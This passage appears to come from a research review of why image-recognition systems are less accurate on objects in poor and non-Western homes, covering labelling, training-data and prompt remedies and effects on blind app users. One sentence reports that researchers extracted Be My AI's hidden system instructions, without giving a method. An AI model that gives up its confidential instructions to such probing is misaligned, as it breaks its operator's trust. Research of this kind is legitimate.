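Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away surface texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and ConvNeXt V2, a newer network, kept 65%. The older-style ResNet-50 therefore depended heavily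 on the shapes of parts, and modern training reduced that dependence.

These tests used clear ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 had already recognised with confidence, so they don't measure what happens in poor homes. They do change how to read the texture ticks, because an annotator who ticks "texture" for a woven mat records that the mat looks different from the prototypes. The weave also changes the edges and small shapes within the picture, and either could cause the mistake. The network trained against texture may likewise have improved for some other reason, since Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that training on repainted pictures can make a network more robust without making it rely more on shape.

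### Misleading backgrounds in newer models

Backgrounds can still mislead large vision-language models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how these models associate objects with their usual backgrounds and may report an object that isn't there. The same kind of association could lead a model to miss a toothbrush that has no basin beside it.

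*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 kinds of misleading association. The researchers started with mistakes GPT-4o had made on real photographs, kept those they could trace to an incidental feature, and added artificial pictures with the same feature. The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The models would score far higher on ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose these questions for their difficulty. The benchmark shows that misleading associations persist in models trained on much larger and more varied data, but it doesn't measure how often they cause mistakes on pictures from poor homes.

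## Do the labels themselves put poorer homes at a disadvantage?

Some of the income gap on Dollar Street arises because some labels record what a family uses an object for rather than what the object is. DeVries and colleagues noted in 2019 that a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be pots and pans that keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has correctly named the object in the picture but is marked wrong.

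An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 photographs labelled "refrigerator" from rich homes all show electric fridges, and a system names 90 of them correctly. Another 100 photographs with the same label, from poor homes, show 60 electric fridges, of which the system names 48 correctly, and 40 clay pots, which it calls pots.

| Scoring method | Rich homes | Poor homes | Gap (points) |
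|---|---|---|---|
| By the label "refrigerator" | 90% | 48% | 42 |
| By what is in the picture | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Electric fridges only | 90% | 80% | 10 |

The same answers produce three different gaps. The 42-point gap includes 40 pots that the system named correctly. The 2-point gap is also misleading, because the easy pots make up for the fridges the system missed. Only the last row compares the same kind of object.

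DeVries and colleagues thought that this kind of labelling affected only a few classes, but Gaviria Rojas and colleagues describe it as the general practice, with every photograph "tagged by function". For example, a picture of a hand may be labelled both "hand palm" and "toothbrush" if it comes from a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers. Having both labels lets the answer "hand" count as correct, but only 638 photographs in the test by Gustafson and colleagues had more than one label. "Refrigerator" was also among the most disputed labels in that test, and reviewers of the disputed cases rejected it 83.5% of the time.

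Richards and colleagues defend the labels as high quality because they came from the households. A family knows best what it uses to keep food cool, so its labels are good evidence of how it lives, but they don't always describe what the image shows.

### Washing clothes without a washing machine

The largest gap in the published tests, the 39.4 points that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found, also depends on an answer key. Their classifiers could only answer with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers paired 96 Dollar Street topics with one ImageNet class each. The full key is in *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022). These are some of the pairs:

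| Dollar Street topic | Only answer counted as right |
|---|---|
| Washing clothes/cleaning | washing machine |
| Doing dishes | dishwasher |
| Source of heat | space heater |
| Light sources | table lamp |
| Soap for hands and body | soap dispenser |
| Medication | medicine cabinet |

If a photograph shows someone scrubbing shirts in a bucket, a classifier gets credit only if "washing machine" is among its five guesses, and "bucket" is counted as wrong. Seventeen of the 96 topics are activities like this one rather than objects.

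The key also lowers accuracy for rich homes. A model has to label a ceiling "tile roof" and a home "manufactured home" to be marked correct, which helps explain why accuracy was only 57.4% even in the richest group. But the key probably lowers accuracy more for poor homes, because washing machines, dishwashers and table lamps are more common in rich ones. Richards and colleagues reused the key for the ImageNet classifiers in their comparison. CLIP, which doesn't need the key, still had a gap of 25.7 points in the test by Gustafson and colleagues.

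GeoDE provides a check on labelling by use, because its contributors photographed objects that the researchers requested by name. CLIP was still 7.1 points less accurate on African images than on European ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but only 60% of African and 59% of Southeast Asian ones. People use fences for much the same purpose everywhere, so a label based on use can't explain that difference. For 31 of the 40 classes, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range that chance would produce. But GeoDE has no income data, so it can't show how much of the income gap would remain if Dollar Street's labels were better.

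### American judges and English names

DeVries and colleagues used only American judges in 2019 because of "external constraints". The judges' own experience could affect close decisions. Someone who has never seen a clay cooler might reject the answer "jar" for a picture of one labelled "refrigerator", while someone who grew up with one might accept it.

DeVries and colleagues thought that using American judges mattered very little. Later studies provide better evidence, because Gaviria Rojas and colleagues and the studies of CLIP scored answers by computer and all found an income gap. American judges may have changed the size of the 2019 gap, but they can't have created the pattern.

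English class names are harder to rule out as a cause, because nearly all the later tests use them too. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote for their pictures, and someone posting a photograph of a clay pot would probably call it a clay pot, whatever it was used for. CLIP's low score for "refrigerator" on a picture of a clay pot may therefore reflect normal English usage.

The choice of noun can matter even for ordinary objects. CLIP's worst class on GeoDE was "dustbin", at 37.3%. The list of labels also includes "waste container", which describes many of the same objects, so in some of those errors CLIP probably chose another acceptable name. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that GeoDE may have been short of stoves early on because some people didn't think of their cooking appliance as a "stove".

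### Separating income from region

Dollar Street's poor homes are not spread evenly around the world. Gustafson and colleagues give these numbers of photographs:

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

(The identical medium-income figures for Africa and Europe may be a copying error.)

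The uneven mix of incomes can produce a regional gap by itself. If CLIP's accuracy for each income group in this study (66.9%, 83.4% and 92.6%) were the same in every region, Africa would still average about 75% and Europe about 88%, a gap of 13 points.

The same problem affects the income gap. Africa supplies 56% of the low-income photographs and 6% of the high-income ones, so a difference between Africa and other regions could look like a difference between poor and rich. Comparing poor Europeans with poor Africans isn't possible as a check, because there are no low-income European photographs. The 280 high-income African photographs probably come from only a handful of homes.

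DeVries and colleagues answered this objection with a test limited to India, where accuracy still rose with income. But the test was small. At the average of about 77 photographs per home, each Indian income group of roughly 200 photographs represents two or three homes, so one unusual home could change a group's score substantially. Greene and colleagues also found that family income predicted accuracy on rooms, even after they accounted for a country's level of development. Together these results are good evidence that income matters apart from geography, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its separate effect.

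### Searching by use instead of by name

In 2023 Nwatu and colleagues called for "flexible labels" that take account of the people who supply the pictures. In December 2025 some of the same researchers tried a version of this. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, described Dollar Street's objects by what people do with them. (An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as sitting or cutting.)

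The researchers removed 21 subjective topics, which left 270. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to state the function of each topic in one short sentence, giving it a bed as an example, and then deleted the topic's name from each sentence. "Bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep", which fits both a straw mat in Malawi and a bed frame in France.

To check the descriptions, three people in each of seven countries (China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia) looked at photographs and answered yes or no to whether the description was accurate. There were 30 questions per country. On average, 90% of the answers were yes, ranging from 86.7% in Nigeria to 96.7% in Romania.

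This check shows that most descriptions were acceptable, but not that people could agree on which ones were bad. The three judges in a country all gave the same answer about 80% of the time. If each had said yes at random nine times in ten, all three would still have agreed on 73% of the questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.27. Such measures become unstable when almost every answer is yes, and the researchers report two others that were much higher (0.83 and 0.73).

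A second set of labels names the object in each photograph. The vision-language model LLaVA wrote a caption, and GPT-4 picked out the object that served the topic's function. The researchers corrected 1,458 of these names by hand. GPT-4o then compared the names with the original topics and found a mismatch for 38.25% of photographs, averaged across topics. That is about twice the 18.1% of labels that Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed. Some of the extra mismatches may be captioning mistakes, since vision-language models struggle with photographs from poor homes.

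Nwatu and colleagues built the atlas from this material. It links 288 objects to 46 functions in 367 pairs, each backed by at least one published source, usually an ethnography. They looked for its 100 rarest objects in the class lists of seven image datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes included 8 of them and GeoDE's 40 included none. Thirty-four were in none of the seven lists, including "clay stove", "jerrycan" and "charpai", a South Asian woven bed. A classifier can't name a charpai correctly if its class list has no name for it. But the 34 also include "LED light" and "laundry pod", and some are only narrower names for a listed class such as "stove", so the count overstates how many objects from poor homes the lists leave out.

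### How much of CLIP's gap disappeared?

In the main experiment, the researchers ran the 2023 search test twice, first with each topic's name and then with the description of its use. The same photographs apparently counted as correct both times. For each topic, they compared recall in the two richer income groups with recall in the two poorer ones.

With descriptions of use, the gap shrank by a median of six percentage points, and by 11 for SigLIP 2. Both results are far too consistent across topics to be due to chance. Average similarity to the right text also rose less steeply with income. The slope for CLIP roughly halved, from 0.004 to 0.002.

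Six points is modest beside the widest gaps, such as the gap of about 56 points for toilet paper in 2023. It is also the median, so the change was smaller than that for half of the topics.

Overall recall fell when CLIP searched by descriptions of an object's use instead of its name. A gap can shrink even when both groups do worse. For example, if recall drops from 60% to 48% in richer homes and from 30% to 24% in poorer ones, the gap narrows by six points. With the descriptions, CLIP did find some stoves, couches and water sources in poor homes that it had missed with the names, but the result can't be read as a six-point improvement for poor homes.

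Some recall was lost because CLIP responded to single words in a description. A search for an object that cleans dishes returned cutlery and crockery. The description of toilet paper, "an object that provides a means to clean oneself", returned equipment for cleaning toilets. The scoring may also have been too strict. Dollar Street has separate topics for "sofa" and "couch", and any sensible description of one fits the other, yet an image of a couch returned for "sofa" counts as a mistake unless it has both labels.

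Combining an object's name with its use, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. Recall rose markedly in the poorer groups and fell slightly in the richer ones. The slope of similarity against income was almost zero (−0.0002). Nwatu and colleagues say this eliminates the disparity, but equal average similarity doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, and recall still varied with income.

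### Refrigerator or clay pot?

One way to read these results is that naming by use is fairer to different ways of living. A family that keeps its food in a clay pot has solved the same problem as a family with an electric fridge, and a search for ways of keeping food cool ought to find both. The opposite reading is that naming by use makes the task easier and hides what a user needs to know. These are four possible answers to a photograph of a clay pot that a family uses as a cooler:

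| Answer | Matches the label "refrigerator" | Names the object | States its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refrigerator" | yes | no | yes |
| "Clay pot" | no | yes | no |
| "Object that keeps food cool" | not by name | no | yes |
| "Clay pot that keeps food cool" | not by name | yes | yes |

The original label marks as correct the only answer that misdescribes the object. This also makes the combined prompts' success harder to interpret. If "a refrigerator that keeps food cold" finds more of the right photographs from poor homes, some of the gain may come from CLIP matching more pots to the word "refrigerator". That is useful to someone studying how families store food, but it is a mistake for someone who wants to know what the object is.

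CLIP's overall recall fell when labels described use, which doesn't fit the charge that such labels make the task easier. Use is often harder to see than form. In the atlas, bowls are used for washing clothes, washing hands, preparing food and serving it, and charcoal appears as toothpaste in a Malawian home and as cooking fuel in a Togolese one. A photograph of a pot on a floor may not show whether it holds water, rice or leftovers, so a label based on use can depend on information that only the family has.

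The stronger objection is that a label such as "object that keeps food cool" leaves out important information. It is true of a clay pot, a cool box and an electric fridge, but anyone deciding whether raw meat will keep until the weekend needs to know which one it is. The fourth answer avoids this problem when the object's use is known or visible, and "clay pot" is the better answer when it isn't.

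A fair test would therefore score the object's name and its use separately. The atlas has labels for both, although people would need to check the object names first. Scoring the same answers by object name at each income level would show how much of the gap comes from Dollar Street's labels. None of these studies did that, so the labels' share is unknown. The labels can't explain the whole gap, because the Nepalese soap that six systems took for food was soap in both name and use.

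## Which changes to data, language and prompts reduce the gap?

Faulty labels explain only part of the gap, so researchers have also tried to improve the models and their prompts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, has had by far the largest effect when the new data included poor homes. Keeping non-English captions narrowed the income gap by about five points in one experiment but by very little in later models. Adding a country's name to the prompt usually helps with African homes but can make a system much worse at finding objects in richer homes.

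### Fine-tuning on Dollar Street

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on new labelled images, using the same method as before. The network keeps most of what it learned from its original training data. If the new images include clay hearths labelled "stove", the network no longer has to classify clay hearths using only what it learned from gas cookers.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tried this with 21,536 Dollar Street images, using 60% of them (roughly 13,000) for training and the rest for evaluation. They kept each family's photographs in the same part, so the network couldn't do well simply by recognising a kitchen it had already seen. They then trained a ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, for 15 passes through the training images.

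The fine-tuned network's top-5 accuracy averaged 75.0% and was similar across the four income groups. According to IEEE Spectrum, it was at least 70% in each. The seven networks without fine-tuning had averaged 18.0% in the poorest group and 57.4% in the richest. Most of that gap disappeared with fine-tuning, as accuracy rose by at least 52 points for the poorest group and at least 12 for the richest.

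Some of this gain probably comes from learning how the dataset labels its pictures. For example, the only accepted label for a picture of someone washing clothes by hand is "washing machine", and a fine-tuned network learns to give that answer from similar pictures in training. The large gain in rich homes also suggests that the networks learned the labels, because they should already have known most of the objects there before fine-tuning. It is unclear how much of the 52-point gain reflects better recognition.

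Gaviria Rojas and colleagues also don't report the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ImageNet, so it's unknown whether fine-tuning made the network worse there. Networks often lose some of their earlier abilities when they are trained on something new. The researchers expect other networks to benefit as much, but they fine-tuned only one. *DataComp* provides a little evidence that fine-tuning works better than general web training. Its models had a smaller gap for the worst-served group than an ImageNet ResNet-50, but they did worse than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street.

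Even with these doubts, a small number of photographs from relevant homes seems to help more than a huge number from the web. Scale alone, in the form of 99 billion extra image-text pairs, added less than two points in the poorest homes. However, the two tests differ in many ways, and only the fine-tuned network had been trained on the test's own labels.

A related remedy is to add GeoDE to the training data. Nwatu and colleagues cite the GeoDE paper as showing that geographically diverse training images improve a model's performance. GeoDE's photographs cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, and at that rate 13,000 photographs would cost about $14,000. But GeoDE is unlikely to include the poorest homes, and photographing those requires sending someone to visit.

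### Choosing what to label

If the labelling budget is small, it makes sense to spend it on images that differ from those a model has already seen. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat and colleagues (2024) use the similarity between images from different places to balance a model's performance against the cost of labelling.

Suppose there is money to label 1,000 photographs of stoves from three countries. Stoves in country A look much like those in the existing training data, so labelling more of them would improve the model little. Stoves in countries B and C look different from the training data but similar to each other, so labelling photographs from B should also help with C, and the money doesn't have to cover both.

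*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024), a later paper from the same research group, reports that this work showed LAION's largest dataset closely resembles images from Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and differs from those of non-Western countries. This suggests that a small budget would be poorly spent on labelling images of American kitchens.

Choosing images this way has two risks. A model that describes poor homes badly may also measure their similarity inaccurately, as CLIP did when it matched beds in Malawi with walls in France. And a budget divided by country could still go mostly to better-off homes, which are easier to reach, so a labelling plan needs to consider income as well.

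### What an English-only filter removes

Filtering web data to keep only English captions also removes the images captioned in other languages. To measure how this affects a model, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained small SigLIP models on three versions of the same web collection: only the image-caption pairs in English, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion examples, and they trained three models on each version to see how much the results varied by chance.

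| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

On Dollar Street, keeping captions in other languages made almost no difference unless the researchers translated them into English. The 0.3-point difference between the first two columns is within the margin of error. The model trained on English text did better, possibly because the class names in the test are in English.

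The income gap changed more than the average did. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% in homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points. This is one of the few clear reductions in the income gap from a change in web data. However, accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for North America and Europe, so some of the narrowing may come from losses in rich homes.

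The ImageNet row shows why developers would still choose the English-only filter. With a fixed amount of training, each pair in another language replaces an English one, and English pairs prepare a model well for ImageNet, which has English class names and many American pictures. A team that compared the models only on ImageNet would pick the English-only version for its 2.1-point lead and would not see the wider income gap.

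Quality filters can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues compared English data with and without a CLIP-based filter. In one comparison, the filter cut the average error rate on Western-oriented tests from 23.2% to 22.1% but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. The other comparisons they report showed the same pattern.

Pouget and colleagues looked for a compromise by using both kinds of data. One model was trained first on the translated data from all languages, then on English-only data for the last sixth of its training. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and was two points better on landmarks (45.9%). A model trained in the reverse order, with the translated data in the last sixth, scored 46.2% on landmarks, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.5%.

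Mixing the two datasets from the start worked at least as well. With a mixture that was five sixths English-only data, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks. However, each new mixture requires a new model, which takes about 12 times as much training as a short fine-tuning run. These compromises are promising, but the comparison uses landmarks, and a model that recognises São Paulo's cathedral may not recognise a stove there.

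### Translating captions before filtering

Nguyen and colleagues got a better result, in which accuracy rose on both ImageNet and GeoDE. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, translated every caption into English and only then removed the pairs whose image and text matched badly. They trained a small CLIP model on each version of the data:

| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
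|---|---|---|
| Filtered, English captions only | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Filtered, original captions | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images with translated captions | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Translated first, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Both filtered sets together | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The third row shows that translation alone makes results worse, probably because machine translation garbles captions, many of which are short, ungrammatical phrases. The benefit comes from filtering after translation, which changes the images that are kept. Only about two thirds of them are also kept when the filter runs on the original captions. A good photograph with a Turkish caption now has a fair chance of being chosen over one with an English caption.

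In a separate comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs each time, translating before selecting them raised GeoDE accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across the six regions. Africa gained the most, at 5.5 points, and Europe the second most. The gap between the two therefore shrank by at most about two points, and the improvement was mostly shared across regions.

Adding other languages helped on ImageNet in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues but hurt in the one by Pouget and colleagues. A likely reason is the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only set had just 16 million pairs, and the model went through them eight times, so any new pictures were useful. Google's collection, used by Pouget and colleagues, has billions of pairs, including plenty in English. Nguyen and colleagues' models were also weak by current standards, though the benefit remained when they were trained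 for ten times as long.

### Multilingual models from 2025

Two major model families have since put these ideas into practice. Google's SigLIP 2 follows the advice to mix languages, taking a tenth of its image-text training pairs from non-English pages. Tschannen and colleagues compare it with the original SigLIP at eight combinations of network size and image resolution. In all eight, Dollar Street accuracy rose, by 0.3 to 3.9 points, and the income gap shrank, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For one large network, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2% on Dollar Street and from 93.6% to 94.9% on GeoDE, while the income gap fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Tschannen and colleagues describe the benefits by income and region as very minor or absent.

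SigLIP 2 also changed the training method, so even these small improvements may have nothing to do with language. The case for language seems weaker still because an older multilingual version of SigLIP had a gap of 31.6 points, compared with 28.4 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size and resolution.

Chuang, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a cleaner test in *MetaCLIP 2*. They collected captions in more than 300 languages without translating them. As CLIP's builders had done for English, they matched the captions against a list of terms and limited the number of image-caption pairs for common terms. Each language has its own list and limit. The limit is lower for languages with less data, because common words would otherwise crowd out rare ones.

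The researchers then trained the same large network on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 13 billion examples | 37.2% | 93.4% | 52.8% | 80.4% |
| Worldwide, 13 billion examples | 37.2% | 94.3% | 65.8% | 79.5% |
| Worldwide, 29 billion examples | 37.9% | 93.4% | 69.0% | 81.3% |

Switching to worldwide data clearly improved accuracy on landmarks but didn't change it on Dollar Street, although Chuang and colleagues say the switch gives significantly better results on culturally diverse tests. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose by 0.7 points only when the network also processed more than twice as many examples. The extra training also removed the drop in ImageNet accuracy that came with worldwide data, so a developer with enough computing power no longer has to choose between accuracy in English and accuracy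 in other languages.

These Dollar Street scores are averages over all homes, so they don't show whether recognition improved for poor homes. They also can't be compared with Google's scores, because the two teams must have run or scored the test differently. Chuang and colleagues report 36.7% for SigLIP 2, while Google reports about 56% for models of the same size.

Web pages in Swahili or Hindi can only help a model recognise objects in poor homes if they show those homes. Training on captions in all languages adds many more pictures of famous buildings, which people photograph and name in every language, but it may add few pictures of the kitchens of families without internet access.

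### Naming the country in the prompt

Changing the prompt, the sentence that CLIP compares with a picture, requires no new pictures and no retraining of the image network. "A photo of a stove" probably matches the kind of stove that was most common in CLIP's training data. Buettner and colleagues tried to direct CLIP towards other kinds by adding the country where the photograph was taken, a description of the local form, or both:

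| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | a photo of a stove |
| After, with the country | a photo of a stove in Burundi |
| With the country and a description | a photo of a bathtub in Japan which is short in length and deep |

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generated the descriptions by listing several visible features for each object in each country. CLIP scored the picture against every feature and averaged the scores, so an object could be recognised without having all of them.

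The researchers tested three versions of CLIP on 95 Dollar Street classes, with every class counting equally. These are the results before and after adding both the country and the descriptions:

| CLIP version | Africa | Europe | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.0% → 43.0% | 53.0% → 56.4% | 15.0 → 13.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 43.7% → 45.3% | 59.1% → 60.8% | 15.4 → 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.9% → 50.8% | 64.3% → 65.5% | 17.4 → 14.7 |

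Accuracy in Africa rose for all three versions, but the gap narrowed for only two. Accuracy fell only slightly elsewhere, by up to 0.4 points in the Americas for two of the versions. Descriptions can also mislead CLIP, which in one case overweighted a listed feature and classified a bed as a rug.

For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, roughly half of the accuracy gain in Africa didn't depend on knowing the country. With ViT-B/16, object descriptions that were the same for every country accounted for 1.9 of the 3.9 points gained. An app could use these descriptions for everyone without asking where they live.

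Buettner and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the location of each photograph. Instead of writing the words before a class name by hand, the training program learns a string of numbers that takes their place. It learned them from just 16 European photographs per class. To stop the prompts from fitting only European homes, the program adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

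$$L = L_{\text{errors}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\cos(w_c, k_c)\right)$$

Here $w_c$ is CLIP's numerical description of the learned prompt for class $c$, and $k_c$ is the average description of that class over 49 countries outside Europe. $N$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$, which was 4 for Dollar Street, sets the strength of the penalty. An average cosine similarity of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the penalty for errors, and a similarity of 0.6 adds 1.6. This keeps the learned prompt for stoves, for example, close to the average description of stoves outside Europe.

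With ViT-B/16, this method was 57.2% accurate in Africa and 73.6% in Europe, which is 10.3 and 9.3 points better than plain CLIP. It therefore raised accuracy in both regions but narrowed the gap between them by only one point. It beat the best earlier prompt-learning method by 2.8 points in Africa and about half a point in Europe. By income, it beat that earlier method by 3.4 points in low-income homes and 0.7 in high-income ones, but its gains over another common method were nearly equal for the two groups (2.5 and 2.1 points).

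The descriptions could also save some labelling, because the prompts learned from European photographs did better on the other continents than ordinary learned prompts trained on 12 local photographs per class (1,140 in total).

### Searching with a country's name

Adding a country's name has a much larger effect in a search, but also a larger downside. Nwatu and colleagues repeated their Dollar Street search test with a multilingual SigLIP model, changing prompts such as "This is a photo of cutlery" to "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon" for each of the 63 countries. Adding the country's own name improved recall for photographs from the two lower income groups in 38 of the 42 countries that had such photographs.

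The name also affected which income groups the search favoured. This is the average recall before and after adding the name of a poor country:

| Household income group | Topic name only | With a poor country's name |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| Lower middle | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Upper middle | 46.1% | 25.5% |
| Richest | 44.4% | 21.9% |

The poorest homes gained 9.7 points and the richest lost 22.5, so the gap reversed. The four groups are about equal in size, so average recall fell from 37% to about 27%. Part of the reason is that the search returns a fixed number of photographs, so each extra one from a poor home takes the place of another. Someone looking for stoves in poor homes would benefit, but the plain prompt would be better for searching a mixed collection.

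Adding the names of African countries to prompts raised recall on photographs from lower-income African homes by an average of 9.4 points, while adding the names of European countries lowered it by 2.7. The researchers also report that prompts with socioeconomic information, such as "from an impoverished country", improved results on lower-income photographs.

Translating the prompt generally lowered recall. When Nwatu and colleagues translated the English prompt into each country's main local language, recall on lower-income photographs fell in 35 of 39 countries. Averaged over 40 languages and all the photographs, recall fell by 2.2 points in the poorest group and 7.5 in the richest. The income gap shrank by about five points, but only because recall fell more in the richest group.

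### Wider gains and narrower gaps

The table below compares the remedies whose effect on a gap can be measured or estimated. Tests and scoring differ between rows, so gap sizes can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Change in the gap (points) | Who gained or lost | What it must know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Dollar Street | income: 39.4 → small | all groups gained, the poorest by far the most | nothing |
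| All languages, translated | income: 32.5 → 27.4 | Africa and South America gained; North America, Europe and ImageNet lost | nothing |
| Translating before filtering | Europe–Africa: narrower by two at most | all regions gained | nothing |
| SigLIP 2 | income: narrower by 0.2 to 1.6 | average accuracy rose | nothing |
| Country and description in the prompt | Europe–Africa: from 2.7 narrower to 0.1 wider | Africa and Europe gained; the Americas changed little | country |
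| Prompts learned with descriptions of 49 countries | Europe–Africa: 17.4 → 16.4 | both regions gained about ten points | nothing |
| A poor country's name in a search | income: 22.9 → −9.3 | the poorest gained; all others lost | country |
| Translated prompt in a search | income: 21.2 → 15.9 | all groups lost | language |

The best remedy depends on whether the aim is to reduce mistakes or to spread them more equally. Prompts learned with descriptions of many countries did little to narrow the gap, but the ten extra correct answers per hundred photographs would really help an African user. The translated search prompt narrowed the gap more but didn't improve results for anyone.

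Prompts that include the country are practical for a phone app, which can usually get the country from the phone. They are less useful for old photographs or pictures from the web, whose origin is often unknown. Household income is much harder to obtain, and many people would object to an app that asked for it or tried to guess it from photos of their kitchen.

Country is an unreliable substitute for income. In the search test, queries naming poor countries favoured photographs from poor homes and worked badly for rich ones. Adding "Kenya" to a prompt could therefore worsen results for a well-off family in Nairobi with an electric cooker. Fine-tuning on a wide range of homes avoids this because the model learns to recognise both a clay hearth and an electric cooker as stoves, without needing information about the household.

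## What does the gap mean for blind and low-vision people who use recognition apps?

A blind person whose app calls soap "food" may have no quick way to tell that the label is wrong, which a sighted person would see at once, and may act on it. No published study appears to have measured the income gap on photographs that blind people took themselves, so it is unknown how much worse this problem is in poor homes. Good evidence shows that recognition apps often make mistakes and that their users miss many of them. The evidence that non-Western objects cause more of these mistakes is thinner and comes mainly from interviews.

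### What the apps do in 2026

A visual assistance app describes surroundings or names objects for blind and low-vision people, usually through a phone's camera and a synthetic voice. Microsoft's Seeing AI reads print, recognises colours and products, and describes scenes. Google's Lookout names nearby objects and helps with tasks such as sorting post and unpacking groceries. Be My Eyes connects users with sighted volunteers by video, and has added Be My AI, a chatbot that describes photographs and answers follow-up questions. Human help is still available. In August 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that customers of Tracfone, an American phone company, could reach the company's trained specialists by live video.

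General-purpose assistants now do much of the same work. Android Authority's *Google's Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026) reports that Guided Vision, a feature of Google's Gemini Live assistant, can read small print and help someone find things around the house. Gemini also describes images and answers questions about them in Android's screen reader, according to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*. Some apps also run on wearables. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) report in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* that ScribeMe, an Egyptian app for phones and Meta's camera glasses, has thousands of users in 140 countries.

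It isn't always clear which model an app uses. Google says its newer features use Gemini, and Be My AI started with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers later got Be My AI to reveal its hidden instructions, which they printed in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The instructions list a knowledge cut-off of June 2024, so Be My Eyes must have switched to a newer model before the researchers extracted them. Test results for an app may therefore not hold a year later.

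Most people with impaired vision live far from the companies that make these apps. WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) estimates that at least 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment, and that distance impairment is four times as common in low- and middle-income regions as in high-income ones. According to a WHO concept note for its *Global status report on eye care and vision impairment (2027)*, 90% of people with unaddressed vision impairment or blindness live in low- and middle-income countries.

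These figures overstate the number of potential app users. They include 826 million people with presbyopia, an age-related loss of near focus that reading glasses correct, and many others who need cataract surgery more than an app. Still, the people who could use such apps live largely in the regions where object recognition has been least accurate.

### Fairness, justice and who does the judging

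Bennett and Keyes (2019) were early to raise the problem. In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, they wrote that systems developed in "a white, western and middle-class context" fail on household objects more common in poor or non-Western homes, and that building such systems into assistive technology risks further harming already marginalised people. For the claim about household objects, they cited only the 2019 accuracy test by DeVries and colleagues. No blind people used an app in that test, and no one had observed the harm to blind users, though it was reasonable to infer.

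The household objects are only a small part of their argument, which is mostly about the difference between fairness and justice. They define fairness as the statistical standard that two cases which differ only in disability should get the same result. When the results differ, developers usually treat this as a fault in the system and add more representative data. Justice also covers who has power over the technology and the repair of past harm.

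If an app recognises gas cookers but not clay stoves, adding photographs of clay stoves to its training data would make it fairer. But this would not settle whether users can correct the app, what the company does with pictures of their kitchens, or whether it would have been better to work on tools that build on touch and hearing. Bennett and Keyes think the focus on fairness keeps people from asking such questions.

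One of their objections, which they take from the ethicist Anna Lauren Hoffmann, is that work on fairness tends to deal with one disadvantage at a time, although many people have several. A test that compares blind people's photographs with ordinary web pictures averages over rich and poor homes. Dollar Street separates rich homes from poor ones, but its photographers were not blind people trying to find out what something was. An app could fail blind people in poor homes badly without either test showing it.

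Bennett and Keyes also worry that recognition apps shift judgement from the user to the device. A white cane gives its user sensations to interpret, whereas an app gives a conclusion, such as "soap". People often defer to technology even when they have information that contradicts it, so a blind person might trust the app over their own sense of touch.

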